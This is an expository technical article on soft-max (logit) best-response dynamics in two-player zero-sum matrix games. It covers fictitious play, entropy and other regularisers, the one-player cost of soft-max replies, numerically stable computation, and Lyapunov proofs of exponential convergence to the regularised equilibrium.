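# Soft-max best-response dynamics in two-player zero-sum games: convergence, temperature and the remaining gap

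## Zero-sum games, saddle points and why the best reply is softened

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Soft-max best-response dynamics are a way for two players to learn good play in such a game, or for a computer to calculate it. Each player gradually shifts towards a reply that favours the better actions but still gives every action some probability. The process settles at a single point near the solution of the game, and a positive number called the temperature determines how near.

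### Matrix games and their value

The simplest zero-sum games have finitely many actions on each side, and a table of numbers A describes them completely. The row player chooses one of n rows, the column player chooses one of m columns at the same moment, and the column player then pays the row player the entry where the two meet, A_ij. A negative entry is a payment in the other direction. Such a game is a matrix game. A small one will serve as the example throughout:

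| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

No pair of single actions is stable in this game. If the players are at row 1 and column 1, the column player would rather move to column 2. The row player then prefers row 2, which sends the column player back to column 1, and the cycle continues. A predictable player does badly, so both have reason to randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. The row player's mixed strategy is x and the column player's is y. If the players randomise independently, the average payment is xᵀAy. The vector Ay lists the row player's average earnings from each row against y, and Aᵀx lists the column player's average payments for each column against x.

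Suppose the row player uses row 1 with probability p. The row player's average payoff is then 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. A cautious row player chooses p to make the smaller of these as large as possible. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the best choice is p = 1/3, where both equal 1/3. Similarly, if the column player uses column 1 with probability q, the two rows have average payoffs of 4q − 1 and 1 − 2q, and the larger of these is smallest at q = 1/3. Both players' optimal strategy is therefore (1/3, 2/3). The row player can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3, and the column player can prevent the row player from averaging more.

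That common number, v, is the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every matrix game has a value, because the payoff the row player can guarantee always equals the payoff the column player can enforce.

### Saddle points and the gap

A saddle point is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. In the example, both players play (1/3, 2/3) at the saddle point. When the column player uses this strategy, both rows earn exactly 1/3, so every mixture gives the row player the same payoff. The row player's proportions still matter because the column player could exploit any others.

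The example has only one saddle point, but a game can have many. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, builds such a game by adding a third column, with both entries 1/4, to the game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The value drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and every p between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes optimal for the row player.

Most pairs of strategies that a learning process passes through are not saddle points, and it helps to have a number for how far off they are. Given a pair (x, y), the row player could earn max_i (Ay)_i by switching to the best row, and the column player could cut the payment to min_j (Aᵀx)_j by switching to the best column. The gap is the first number minus the second. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, starts from the inequality that makes this a sensible measure:

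min_j (Aᵀx)_j ≤ xᵀAy ≤ max_i (Ay)_i

The right-hand term minus the middle term is what the row player could gain, and the middle term minus the left-hand term is what the column player could gain. The gap is the sum of these two gains. It is never negative, and it is zero only at a saddle point. The value v also lies between the two outer terms, so computing them gives upper and lower bounds on v without solving the game.

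When both players in the example choose evenly, (1/2, 1/2), the expected payments are 1 and 0 for the two rows and also 1 and 0 for the two columns. The maximum over rows is 1 and the minimum over columns is 0, so the gap is 1. The average payment at this pair is 1/2, and each player could improve on it by 1/2.

An ε-saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. A gap of at most ε is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the even pair is a 1/2-saddle point with a gap of 1.

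### Fictitious play and its jumps

A best reply is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Fictitious play, the oldest learning procedure in game theory, uses only best replies. George W. Brown proposed it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper as an algorithm for finding the value of a game. In each round, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies with which the opponent has used each action so far. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players updated in turn in Brown's own version. In nearly all later work, they move at the same time.

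Robinson proved that in every matrix game, under either order of moves, the upper and lower bounds computed from these running frequencies converge to v. The proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. If every row and column has been a best reply at some point during a long stretch of rounds, the players' accumulated totals cannot be far apart, because no total changes in one round by more than the largest entry of A. If some row or column has never been a best reply during that stretch, the players have in effect played a smaller game, for which the result already holds.

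The UCLA lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* give two advantages of the method as an algorithm. It is simple, and a user can stop at any time and know how accurate the answer is. Convergence is generally slow, but in the notes' three-by-three example, whose value is 0.5, thirteen rounds are enough to place the value between 0.385 and 0.5.

The problem arises when the players repeatedly choose best replies to each other's past play. In the example game, the row player's best reply is row 1 when the past frequency of column 1 is above 1/3, and row 2 when it is below. The column player's best reply is column 2 when the past frequency of row 1 is above 1/3, and column 1 when it is below. If both players start with their first action, move simultaneously and break ties in favour of the first action, the row player's choices are as follows.

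| Rounds | Row player's action | Overall share of row 1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Row 1 every time | 1.00 |
| 5–17 | Row 2 every time | 0.24 |
| 18–28 | Row 1 every time | 0.54 |
| 29–54 | Row 2 every time | 0.28 |
| 55–70 | Row 1 every time | 0.44 |
| 71–105 | Row 2 every time | 0.30 |

The share in the last column oscillates around 1/3 and gets closer to it, but the behaviour in the middle column does not converge. The row player never randomises, and the runs of each action get longer.

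This does not depend on the starting point. Unless the opponent's frequency is exactly 1/3, one row is strictly better and the best reply puts all its weight there. The best reply is row 2 at a frequency of 0.33 and row 1 at 0.34. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, conclude more generally that behaviour under fictitious play can never converge to a mixed equilibrium, even when beliefs converge. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls the convergence of averages learning only in a weak sense, and reserves the stronger sense for processes in which the strategies players use in each period converge.

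The averages are enough for someone who only wants the value of a game or a good strategy to use later, since both can be read off the frequencies. Beliefs also converge, which is enough if a mixed equilibrium describes what each player believes about the other. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, accept this defence of the averages only if players ignore the cycles in their own and their opponent's play, and they doubt that players would. In rock-paper-scissors, for most starting beliefs, each player's frequencies approach one third for every action, but the share of rounds in which they tie goes to zero, whereas players mixing independently would tie a third of the time.

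An opponent who notices the pattern can also profit from it. *Approximating the Solution* includes an exercise in which one player must always choose a best reply to the other's past choices, and the other, knowing this, earns twice the value of the game. In the example here, a row player who foresees the column player's choice and matches it earns 3 about a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 5/3, which is five times the game's value of 1/3. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an opponent who can predict the next action can always choose against it. *Conditional Universal Consistency* uses this argument to show that any rule with a performance guarantee against every possible opponent must randomise at least some of the time.

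The best reply is also mathematically inconvenient because at a tie it is a set of strategies, so the continuous-time process can follow several paths from one starting point, as Hofbauer and Sandholm note. In a game with many saddle points, even the averages may fail to converge. Moon proves that in games like the three-column one above, the row player's frequencies approach the set of optimal strategies but, if they start outside it, cannot converge to any single point in it.

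### The soft-max reply

The remedy is to replace the jump with a slope. Instead of putting all the weight on the best action, the row player gives each row a probability that grows smoothly with its payoff:

x_i = exp((Ay)_i / τ) / Σ_k exp((Ay)_k / τ)

This is the soft-max reply to y, with temperature τ > 0. The column player, who wants payments to be small, uses the same formula with a minus sign in front of each cost (Aᵀx)_j. The soft-max reply exactly maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, a measure of how evenly a strategy spreads its probability.

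With two actions, the soft-max reply depends only on the difference between their payoffs. In the example, row 1 earns 6q − 2 more than row 2, so the soft-max reply plays row 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(6q − 2)/τ)). The table shows this probability for three strategies of the column player.

| Reply | q = 0.33 | q = 0.34 | q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft-max, τ = 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.599 | 0.99995 |
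| Soft-max, τ = 1 | 0.495 | 0.510 | 0.731 |
| Soft-max, τ = 10 | 0.4995 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

At τ = 10 the row player plays each row with probability close to 1/2, whatever the opponent does. At τ = 0.1 the reply to an opponent who mixes evenly is almost exactly a best reply, but near q = 1/3 the reply still changes gradually with q. Whether a temperature is low depends on the size of the payoffs, because τ is in the same units. If every entry of A were ten times larger, τ = 1 would produce the replies that τ = 0.1 produces now.

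The drawback of the slope is that two players who both use soft-max replies cannot settle at the saddle point of this game. At q = 1/3 the two rows earn the same, so the row player's soft-max reply is (1/2, 1/2) at every temperature, but the row player's saddle-point strategy is (1/3, 2/3). The players can settle only at a soft-max equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are soft-max replies to each other, which in this example is some distance from the saddle point.

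The idea came into game theory from several directions within a few years. Fudenberg and Kreps (1993) supposed that in every round each player's payoffs receive a small random shock that only that player sees. The player nearly always has one strictly best action given the shock and takes it, but the choice looks random to the opponent, who can't see the shock. The probability of each action now varies continuously with the player's beliefs, and behaviour can converge to a mixture without anyone deliberately randomising. They took this interpretation of mixed strategies from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who proposed it in 1973. Shocks with one particular distribution produce exactly the soft-max formula.

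Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, studied a version of fictitious play in which each action's probability is an exponential function of its payoff against the opponent's past frequencies. They showed that this rule guarantees a player nearly as much as the best reply to those frequencies would have earned, whatever the opponent does. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium between players who make such noisy choices and fitted it to data from laboratory experiments. Its logit version, the logit quantal response equilibrium, is the same as the soft-max equilibrium. The noisy choice rule is older, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to mathematical psychologists and statisticians.

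Because the idea has so many origins, its notation varies, which can mislead readers who move between sources. Hofbauer and Sandholm write η for the temperature and call it the noise level. Others write ε, which is easy to confuse with the ε of an ε-saddle point. Work on quantal response usually uses λ for the inverse temperature 1/τ, and other authors use β, so a large value means a sharp reply and zero means a uniform one. In the sections below, τ is the temperature, ε is the gap, and β is the step size.

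## Computing the soft-max reply: entropy, its alternatives and the cost to one player

### Deriving the reply from entropy

Hold the opponent's strategy fixed for now, so that each of a player's n actions has a definite average payoff. Let the vector u list these payoffs: Ay for the row player and −Aᵀx for the column player. The soft-max reply maximises

x·u + τH(x), where H(x) = −Σ x_i log x_i

and log is the natural logarithm. The entropy H is 0 when one action has all the probability and log n when all n actions are equally likely, so the extra term rewards even mixing. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, interpret terms of this kind as a control cost: an even mixture may be easier to carry out than one that uses some action once in a thousand rounds.

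Suppose the player moves a little probability from action k to action i. The average payoff changes at the rate u_i − u_k, and τH changes at the rate τ(log x_k − log x_i). At a maximum the two changes cancel for every pair of actions, so u_i − τ log x_i is the same number for all of them. Call this number L. Then x_i = exp((u_i − L)/τ), and since the probabilities sum to one,

L = τ log Σ exp(u_i/τ).

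Substituting L back into the expression for x_i gives the soft-max formula. Every action gets positive probability because the slope of the entropy is infinite at zero, so giving an unused action a small enough probability always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected payoff.

A short calculation confirms that this balance point is the maximum. For any other mixed strategy z, replacing u_i by L + τ log x_i gives

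z·u + τH(z) = L − τ Σ z_i log(z_i/x_i).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far z is from x. It is never negative and is zero only when z = x. The soft-max reply is therefore the only maximiser, and the maximum is L.

L is the log-sum-exp of the payoffs. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, give its bounds:

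max u ≤ L ≤ max u + τ log n

These bounds follow because Σ exp(u_i/τ) is at least its largest term and at most n times that term. Some writers on optimisation use "soft-max" to mean L, a smooth version of the maximum, rather than the strategy x. In the example game, when the column player mixes evenly, the rows earn 1 and 0. At τ = 1, L is log(e + 1) = 1.313, which lies between the bounds of 1 and 1.693.

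### What the reply costs

L includes the entropy bonus, so the player's actual payoff is lower: x·u = L − τH(x). *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) uses this identity to bound the loss from soft-max selection, and one more step makes the loss exact. The best action always has the largest probability, so for that action u_i = L + τ log x_i becomes max u = L − τH_∞(x), where H_∞(x) = −log(max_i x_i) is the min-entropy. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

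max u − x·u = τ(H(x) − H_∞(x)).

With payoffs of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the soft-max reply is (0.731, 0.269). Its entropy is 0.582 and its min-entropy is 0.313, so the row player gives up the difference, 0.269. Direct calculation gives the same loss, since the player chooses row 2 with probability 0.269 and receives 1 less than from row 1 each time.

A soft-max reply is evenly mixed only when all the actions earn the same, so the player loses nothing by mixing evenly. In the formula, H and H_∞ both equal log n and cancel. High entropy therefore does not mean that the reply is poor. The loss is also small when one action earns much more than the others, because the player rarely uses the others. It is largest between these two cases, as the figures for two actions show.

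| Lead of the better action | Probability of the worse action | Payoff given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5τ | 0.378 | 0.189τ |
| 1τ | 0.269 | 0.269τ |
| 1.28τ | 0.218 | 0.278τ |
| 2τ | 0.119 | 0.238τ |
| 4τ | 0.018 | 0.072τ |

The usual bound on the loss is τ log n, which follows from H ≤ log n and H_∞ ≥ 0. No payoffs reach this bound, because H equals log n only when H_∞ does too. Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, find that the largest possible loss is τW((n−1)/e), where W is Lambert's function and W(z) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = z.

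They first show that in the worst case all the actions other than the best have the same payoff. That leaves one unknown, the lead Δ of the best action, and the loss is

(n − 1)Δ / (exp(Δ/τ) + n − 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = τ(W + 1), with W evaluated at (n−1)/e. At this lead the best action has probability 1/(1 + W), so the loss is Δ · W/(1 + W) = τW.

| Number of actions | Usual bound | Sharp bound | Best action's probability in the worst case |
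|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69τ | 0.28τ | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.30τ | 1.10τ | 0.48 |
| 100 | 4.61τ | 2.63τ | 0.28 |
| 1000 | 6.91τ | 4.42τ | 0.18 |

The usual bound is too high by a factor of 2.5 for two actions and about 1.6 for a thousand. In the example game, a player willing to lose 0.01 can use a temperature of 0.036 rather than the 0.014 obtained from the usual bound. These losses are for one player against a fixed opponent; at a soft-max equilibrium, the two players' losses add up to the gap.

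### Sensitivity and payoff units

Halving the temperature τ halves the soft-max reply's worst-case loss but doubles its maximum sensitivity to payoffs. The probability of action i rises with its payoff at the rate x_i(1 − x_i)/τ, which is at most 1/(4τ). In the example, moving the column player's q from 0.33 to 0.34 raises row 1's lead by 0.06. At τ = 0.1, the bound limits the resulting increase in row 1's probability to 0.15, and the actual increase is 0.149.

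The temperature τ is in payoff units, so multiplying every payoff by a positive number has the same effect as dividing τ by that number. A temperature of 0.1 with payoffs in euros is equivalent to 10 with the same payoffs in cents. Hofbauer and Hopkins add that changing the units does not change the Nash equilibria but can move the soft-max equilibrium, unless τ changes in proportion.

Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change the reply, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Only the spread of the payoffs matters, so it is sensible to compare temperatures across games as shares of the range of A. The entries in the example run from −1 to 3, so τ = 0.1 is 2.5% of the range. Lu and colleagues take rewards between 0 and 1, where τ = 0.1 would be 10% of the range.

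### The same reply from random shocks

The random payoff shocks of Fudenberg and Kreps give the same formula when the shocks to different actions are independent and follow the Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, in which a shock is below c with probability exp(−exp(−c/τ − γ)). Euler's constant γ, about 0.577, makes the average shock zero.

A change of variable shows why this works. Let T_i = exp(−(u_i + shock_i)/τ − γ). The player takes the action with the highest total of payoff and shock, which is the action with the smallest T_i. The chance that T_i exceeds t is exp(−t·exp(u_i/τ)), so T_i is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at random at an average rate of exp(u_i/τ). With n independent events of this kind, the chance that event i occurs first is its share of the combined rate, exp(u_i/τ) / Σ exp(u_k/τ), which is the soft-max probability.

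L is also the player's average payoff with the shocks included, and the entropy bonus τH(x) is the average shock on the action the player takes. If the shocks are real benefits that the matrix A leaves out, the player is choosing optimally in every round and the soft-max reply loses nothing. But someone who uses the formula to solve the game with matrix A does lose payoff.

Other distributions of shocks give other reply rules, and Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that each of these rules also maximises average payoff minus some fixed penalty on the mixed strategy. The theorem requires only that the shocks' joint density is positive everywhere and that the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs, so the shocks need not be independent or have the same distribution. The proof starts from the fact that raising the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i at the same rate as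 raising the payoff of i lowers the probability of j. The choice probabilities are therefore the partial derivatives of a single convex function of the payoffs, which for the soft-max reply is L. The penalty on a strategy x is the largest value, over all payoff vectors u, of x·u minus that function. For L, this penalty is −τH(x). A proof about penalised replies therefore also covers players with random shocks.

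The converse is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more actions, no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices given by the log-barrier penalty, −Σ log x_i. Under any shock rule, raising the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i, but by less once the payoff of a third action k has also risen, because k is then the best action in some of the cases where i and j were close. Under the log barrier, the rise in k's payoff instead makes the reduction larger when i, j and k all have small probabilities, for example 0.1 each with 0.7 on a fourth action. Hofbauer and Hopkins state the counterexample for five or more actions, but the original proof needs only four.

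*Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) describes the difference in terms of substitutes and complements. With random shocks, actions can only be substitutes, so a rise in one action's payoff lowers the probabilities of the others. Some penalties also allow complements, where a rise in one action's payoff makes another action more likely. Under the log barrier, all actions are substitutes, and it fails only the subtler condition on three actions.

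### Other regularisers

A penalty V used in this way is called a regulariser, and the reply maximises x·u − τV(x). For entropy, V = −H. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, requires V to be strictly convex, with a positive definite second derivative, and its slope to become infinite as any probability approaches zero. Strict convexity gives a single reply that varies smoothly with the payoffs, and the infinite slope gives every action positive probability. Under these conditions, the reply approaches the set of best replies as τ goes to zero.

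Entropy is practical because it gives an explicit formula for the reply. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that no other regulariser gives a rule of the form w(u_i) / Σ w(u_k), where each action's weight depends only on its own payoff. The effect of u_j on the probability of action i must equal the effect of u_i on the probability of action j. This makes w′/w constant, so w must be an exponential.

For the log barrier, Mukherjee and Roy (2021), in *Regularized Bayesian best response learning in finite games*, give the reply as x_i = τ/(θ − u_i), where θ is the number above max u that makes the probabilities sum to one. A computer has to search for θ, which lies between max u + τ and max u + nτ. The one-player loss follows from the formula. Summing x_i(θ − u_i) = τ over all actions gives θ − x·u = nτ, and for the best action θ − max u = τ/max_i x_i, so the player gives up

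τ(n − 1/max_i x_i).

An even reply again has zero loss. As the best action's advantage grows, the loss rises towards τ(n − 1) instead of falling back to zero, because the probability of a poor action shrinks only in inverse proportion to its shortfall. With a thousand actions, the loss can come close to 999τ, compared with at most 4.42τ under entropy.

Tsallis entropy is a family of regularisers with a parameter q between 0 and 1. Its replies are proportional to 1/(θ − u_i) raised to the power 1/(1 − q). In Mukherjee and Roy's version, q near 1 gives the soft-max reply and q near 0 gives the log-barrier reply. Mukherjee and Roy divide the entropy by q − q², while *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) divides it by 1 − q, so the same τ and q produce different replies in the two papers.

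Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, drop the requirement of an infinite slope. Their main example is the quadratic penalty ½Σ x_i², for which the reply is the mixed strategy closest to the vector u/τ. This reply can give some actions exactly zero probability, and a player's path can have a kink whenever the player starts or stops using an action.

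The table compares the row player's replies in the example game at τ = 0.1. The column player plays column 1 with probability q. Row 1 leads by 0.04 when q = 0.34 and by 1 when q = 0.50.

| Regulariser | Probability of row 2 at q = 0.34 | Probability of row 2 at q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.300 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.401 | 0.00005 |
| Tsallis, parameter ½, Mukherjee and Roy's scaling | 0.430 | 0.028 |
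| Log barrier | 0.450 | 0.090 |

The same τ produces different degrees of softness across rows because the penalties have different curvatures. A user could adjust τ to bring the figures for q = 0.34 together, but bad actions would still disappear at different rates.

That slow decline can also be useful when players see only their own payoffs. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) uses the log barrier in this setting because in every round it limits how much a noisy estimate can move the strategy, whereas entropy limits this only on average.

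*Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, 2020) compares rules by how well they trade off closeness to the maximum against sensitivity to the payoffs. The best rule depends on how these are measured. The exponential formula is optimal for the average shortfall when sensitivity is measured by Rényi divergence, which is based on ratios of probabilities. A piecewise-linear rule is optimal when every action in use must come within a fixed distance of the maximum and sensitivity is measured by ordinary distance between strategies. According to the paper, the piecewise-linear rule does better in game theory applications. For the smooth dynamics it has the same drawback as the quadratic penalty, because it can give some actions zero probability.

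### Avoiding overflow

Coding the soft-max formula directly works until the temperature is low. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the largest exponents that standard number formats can handle: about 710 in double precision, 88.7 in single and 11.0 in half. A payoff of 3 at τ = 0.004 gives an exponent of 750, too large even for double precision. If every exponent is below about −744, all the exponentials round to zero and the program divides zero by zero.

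The standard remedy relies on the fact that adding a constant to all payoffs leaves the reply unchanged. The program

1. finds the largest payoff, M = max u;
2. computes w_i = exp((u_i − M)/τ) for each action;
3. divides each w_i by the sum of them all.

Every w_i is now between 0 and 1, and the best action has w_i = 1, so their sum lies between 1 and n. Some w_i may still round to zero, but those are negligible compared with 1. The same w_i also give L = M + τ log Σ w_i.

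Blanchard and colleagues find that this version is about as accurate as the direct formula when nothing overflows. They advise against a common variant, exp((u_i − L)/τ), which avoids dividing by the sum but tends to produce larger errors, particularly when the exponents are large or widely spread.

Computing entropy directly can fail when a probability has rounded to zero, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. A program can instead compute log x_i as (u_i − M)/τ − log Σ w_i, which stays finite. If it needs only the payoff given up, it can skip the entropies and sum x_i(M − u_i), which avoids cancellation because no term is negative.

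## Running the dynamics in continuous time, and the proof that they converge

A soft-max reply is simple to compute while the opponent stands still. In the dynamics both players adjust at once, so each player's target moves as the player approaches it. The equations are

ẋ = p(y) − x
ẏ = q(x) − y

where the dot means rate of change over time, p(y) is the row player's soft-max reply to y, and q(x) is the column player's soft-max reply to x. In the example game, the letters p and q earlier stood for single probabilities; those are now x₁, the probability of row 1, and y₁, the probability of column 1.

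Each player's mixture moves straight toward the current soft-max reply, at a speed proportional to the distance left. In a short time dt, the player replaces a fraction dt of the old mixture with the reply, so e^(−1), or about 37%, of the starting mixture remains after one unit of time. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that exactly one trajectory leaves each starting point, because the soft-max replies are single-valued and smooth.

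Hofbauer and Hopkins interpret x and y either as the average behaviour in two large populations whose members gradually revise their choices, or as how often two players who meet repeatedly have chosen each action. In the second case, each new round counts for less as the history grows, so after T rounds the frequencies move at a rate of 1/T. Sorin (2011), in *On Some Global and Unilateral Adaptive Dynamics*, shows that measuring time by the logarithm of T removes this factor. A quantity that shrinks like e^(−t) in the equations above therefore shrinks like 1/T in the continuous version of fictitious play.

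### Exact best replies

The proof is shortest without any smoothing. Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, established the rate for this case, and Sorin gives the argument in a few lines. Let r be a best reply to y and s a best reply to x, and let the players follow ẋ = r − x and ẏ = s − y. The gap is

w = rᵀAy − xᵀAs.

The first term changes as y moves. It could also change when r switches to another row, but at the moment of a switch the old and new rows earn the same, so the switch itself has no effect. This is an instance of the envelope theorem. The first term therefore changes at the rate rᵀA(s − y), and by the same reasoning the second changes at the rate (r − x)ᵀAs. Subtracting gives

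ẇ = (rᵀAs − rᵀAy) − (rᵀAs − xᵀAs) = −w.

The payoff rᵀAs, which the two replies would earn against each other, drops out because both players' payoffs come from the same matrix A. The gap is therefore exactly e^(−t) times its starting value, in every matrix game and from every starting point. In the example, the even pair has a gap of 1, so the gap is 0.37 at t = 1 and 0.01 at t = 4.6. Sorin adds that the argument also proves the minimax theorem, since the upper and lower bounds on the value must meet.

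In the example, as in fictitious play, the replies r and s keep switching between single actions, faster and faster as x and y approach (1/3, 2/3).

*Best response dynamics for continuous zero-sum games* (Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) extends the result to payoffs F(x, y) that are concave in x and convex in y. Concavity means that moving a small fraction of the way towards a better strategy gives at least that fraction of the full gain. The equation ẇ = −w then becomes the inequality ẇ ≤ −w, so the gap falls at least as fast as before.

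That extension already covers the soft-max dynamics. Consider the payoff

xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y).

The altered payoff is concave in x and convex in y. The row player's exact best reply is the soft-max reply p(y), because the row player's choice does not affect the last term. Soft-max dynamics in the original game are thus exact best-reply dynamics in a slightly altered zero-sum game, and the gap of the altered game must fall at least as fast as e^(−t).

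### Hofbauer and Hopkins's proof

Hofbauer and Hopkins had proved convergence two years earlier by a direct calculation. It takes longer, but it also shows that there is only one rest point, and it makes visible what the zero-sum property contributes. They work with the regularised gap, for which V stands from now on (a regulariser other than entropy will be R). It has one part for each player:

V₁ = [pᵀAy + τH(p)] − [xᵀAy + τH(x)]
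V₂ = [−xᵀAq + τH(q)] − [−xᵀAy + τH(y)]
V = V₁ + V₂

Here p and q are short for p(y) and q(x). V₁ is what the row player could gain by switching to the soft-max reply, counting the entropy bonus, and V₂ is the same for the column player. Neither can be negative, and both are zero only if each player is already using the soft-max reply. So V is zero at a soft-max equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

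The term xᵀAy enters V₁ with a minus sign and V₂ with a plus sign, so it cancels in V. The remaining terms are the log-sum-exp of the row player's payoffs, which depends only on y, the log-sum-exp of the column player's, which depends only on x, and −τH(x) − τH(y). The first two are convex and the entropy terms are strictly convex, so V is strictly convex in the pair (x, y). If two different pairs both had V = 0, V would be negative halfway between them, but V is never negative. So there is at most one soft-max equilibrium. At least one exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, since the two replies together map pairs of mixed strategies continuously into pairs of mixed strategies.

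**The change in V₁.** Three things move: the reply p, the opponent's strategy y and the player's own strategy x. The movement of p has no first-order effect, because p is already the maximiser. The movement of y contributes (p − x)ᵀAẏ. For the movement of x, recall that (Ay)_i − τ log p_i is the same number for every row. This allows τ log p_i to replace (Ay)_i, since the components of ẋ add up to zero and any constant disappears. The result is

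V̇₁ = −τ Σ (p_i − x_i)(log p_i − log x_i) + (p − x)ᵀA(q − y).

**The change in V₂.** The column player's payoffs have the opposite sign, so the same steps give

V̇₂ = −τ Σ (q_j − y_j)(log q_j − log y_j) − (p − x)ᵀA(q − y).

The last term in each line is a cross term, which measures how one player's movement changes what the other could gain. These two terms cancel when the lines are added. In the remaining sums, every product is positive or zero, because log p_i exceeds log x_i whenever p_i exceeds x_i. V therefore falls at every moment until x = p and y = q.

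The cancellation matters because the cross terms can be much larger than the other terms. In the example at τ = 0.1, with both players mixing evenly, the row player shifts towards row 1 and the column player towards column 2. The first sum contributes −0.5 to V̇₁ and the second −0.5 to V̇₂, while the cross terms contribute −1.5 and +1.5. The row player's possible gain therefore falls at a rate of 2, but the column player's rises at a rate of 1 because the growing weight on row 1 makes column 1 worse for the column player. Only the total is certain to fall. A function like V, which decreases along every trajectory until the process is at rest, is called a Lyapunov function.

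Hofbauer and Hopkins do the calculation for any strictly convex regulariser R with an infinite slope at zero probability. In *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I*, Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021) drop the infinite-slope condition, so their result also covers the quadratic penalty. They study a single large population and replace the zero-sum condition with monotonicity, which requires (F(x′) − F(x))·(x′ − x) ≤ 0 for the payoff vectors F at any two states x and x′. A monotone game also has exactly one regularised equilibrium, and every trajectory converges to it.

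### The rate, from KL divergence

With entropy as the regulariser, V has a simple form. Write the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of x from z as

KL(x‖z) = Σ x_i log(x_i/z_i).

Swapping x and z generally changes its value. The derivation of the soft-max reply showed that any other strategy x falls short of the maximum by exactly τKL(x‖p). That shortfall is V₁, so

V = τ[KL(x‖p(y)) + KL(y‖q(x))].

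Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) prove this identity in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* and stress that it depends on the game being zero-sum. The identity also gives a practical test, because someone running the process can compute V from the current strategies and their replies without knowing the rest point.

The sums in V̇₁ and V̇₂ are KL divergences too. Multiplying out Σ (p_i − x_i)(log p_i − log x_i) gives KL(p‖x) + KL(x‖p), the divergence taken in both directions. Hence

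V̇ = −V − τ[KL(p‖x) + KL(q‖y)] ≤ −V,

and V(t) ≤ e^(−t)V(0). The temperature affects the size of V but does not appear in the exponent. For a general differentiable R, the convexity argument of Hofbauer and Sorin yields the same bound.

Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2023), in *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow*, obtain the corresponding inequality for strategies that are probability densities and payoffs that may be nonlinear. They contrast this flow with the Fisher–Rao gradient flow, another entropy-regularised process, whose known convergence rate deteriorates exponentially as the regularisation goes to zero. The best-response flow's rate comes from the −x and −y terms in its equations, which remove the old mixture at the same speed whatever the reply is.

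Lascu and colleagues also include a factor α in both equations, which changes the bound to e^(−αt). Since α can be any positive number, the continuous-time rate depends partly on how time is scaled. It does not measure how much computation a solution needs, which depends on how large a step the process can safely take. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that discrete, random steps add an error term to the inequality.

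### The strategies themselves converge

A small V means that each player is close to the soft-max reply. It must also mean that the pair is close to the soft-max equilibrium (x\*, y\*), and Lascu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise:

τ[KL(x‖x\*) + KL(y‖y\*)] ≤ V.

In a matrix game, V compares each player's present strategy with the best possible reply, so it is at least as large as the same comparison with x\* and y\* in place of the best replies. This gives V ≥ G(x\*, y) − G(x, y\*), where G(x, y) = xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y) is the altered payoff. The right-hand side is the sum of G(x\*, y) − G(x\*, y\*) and G(x\*, y\*) − G(x, y\*). Since x\* and y\* are soft-max replies to each other, these two differences are exactly τKL(y‖y\*) and τKL(x‖x\*), so V ≥ τKL(x‖x\*) + τKL(y‖y\*).

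Pinsker's inequality turns these divergences into ordinary differences in probability. With two actions on each side it gives

(x₁ − x₁\*)² + (y₁ − y₁\*)² ≤ V/(2τ).

The temperature τ is in the denominator here, so at a low temperature V must be correspondingly smaller to guarantee that the strategies are close to equilibrium. Because V falls exponentially, the extra waiting time grows only with log(1/τ).

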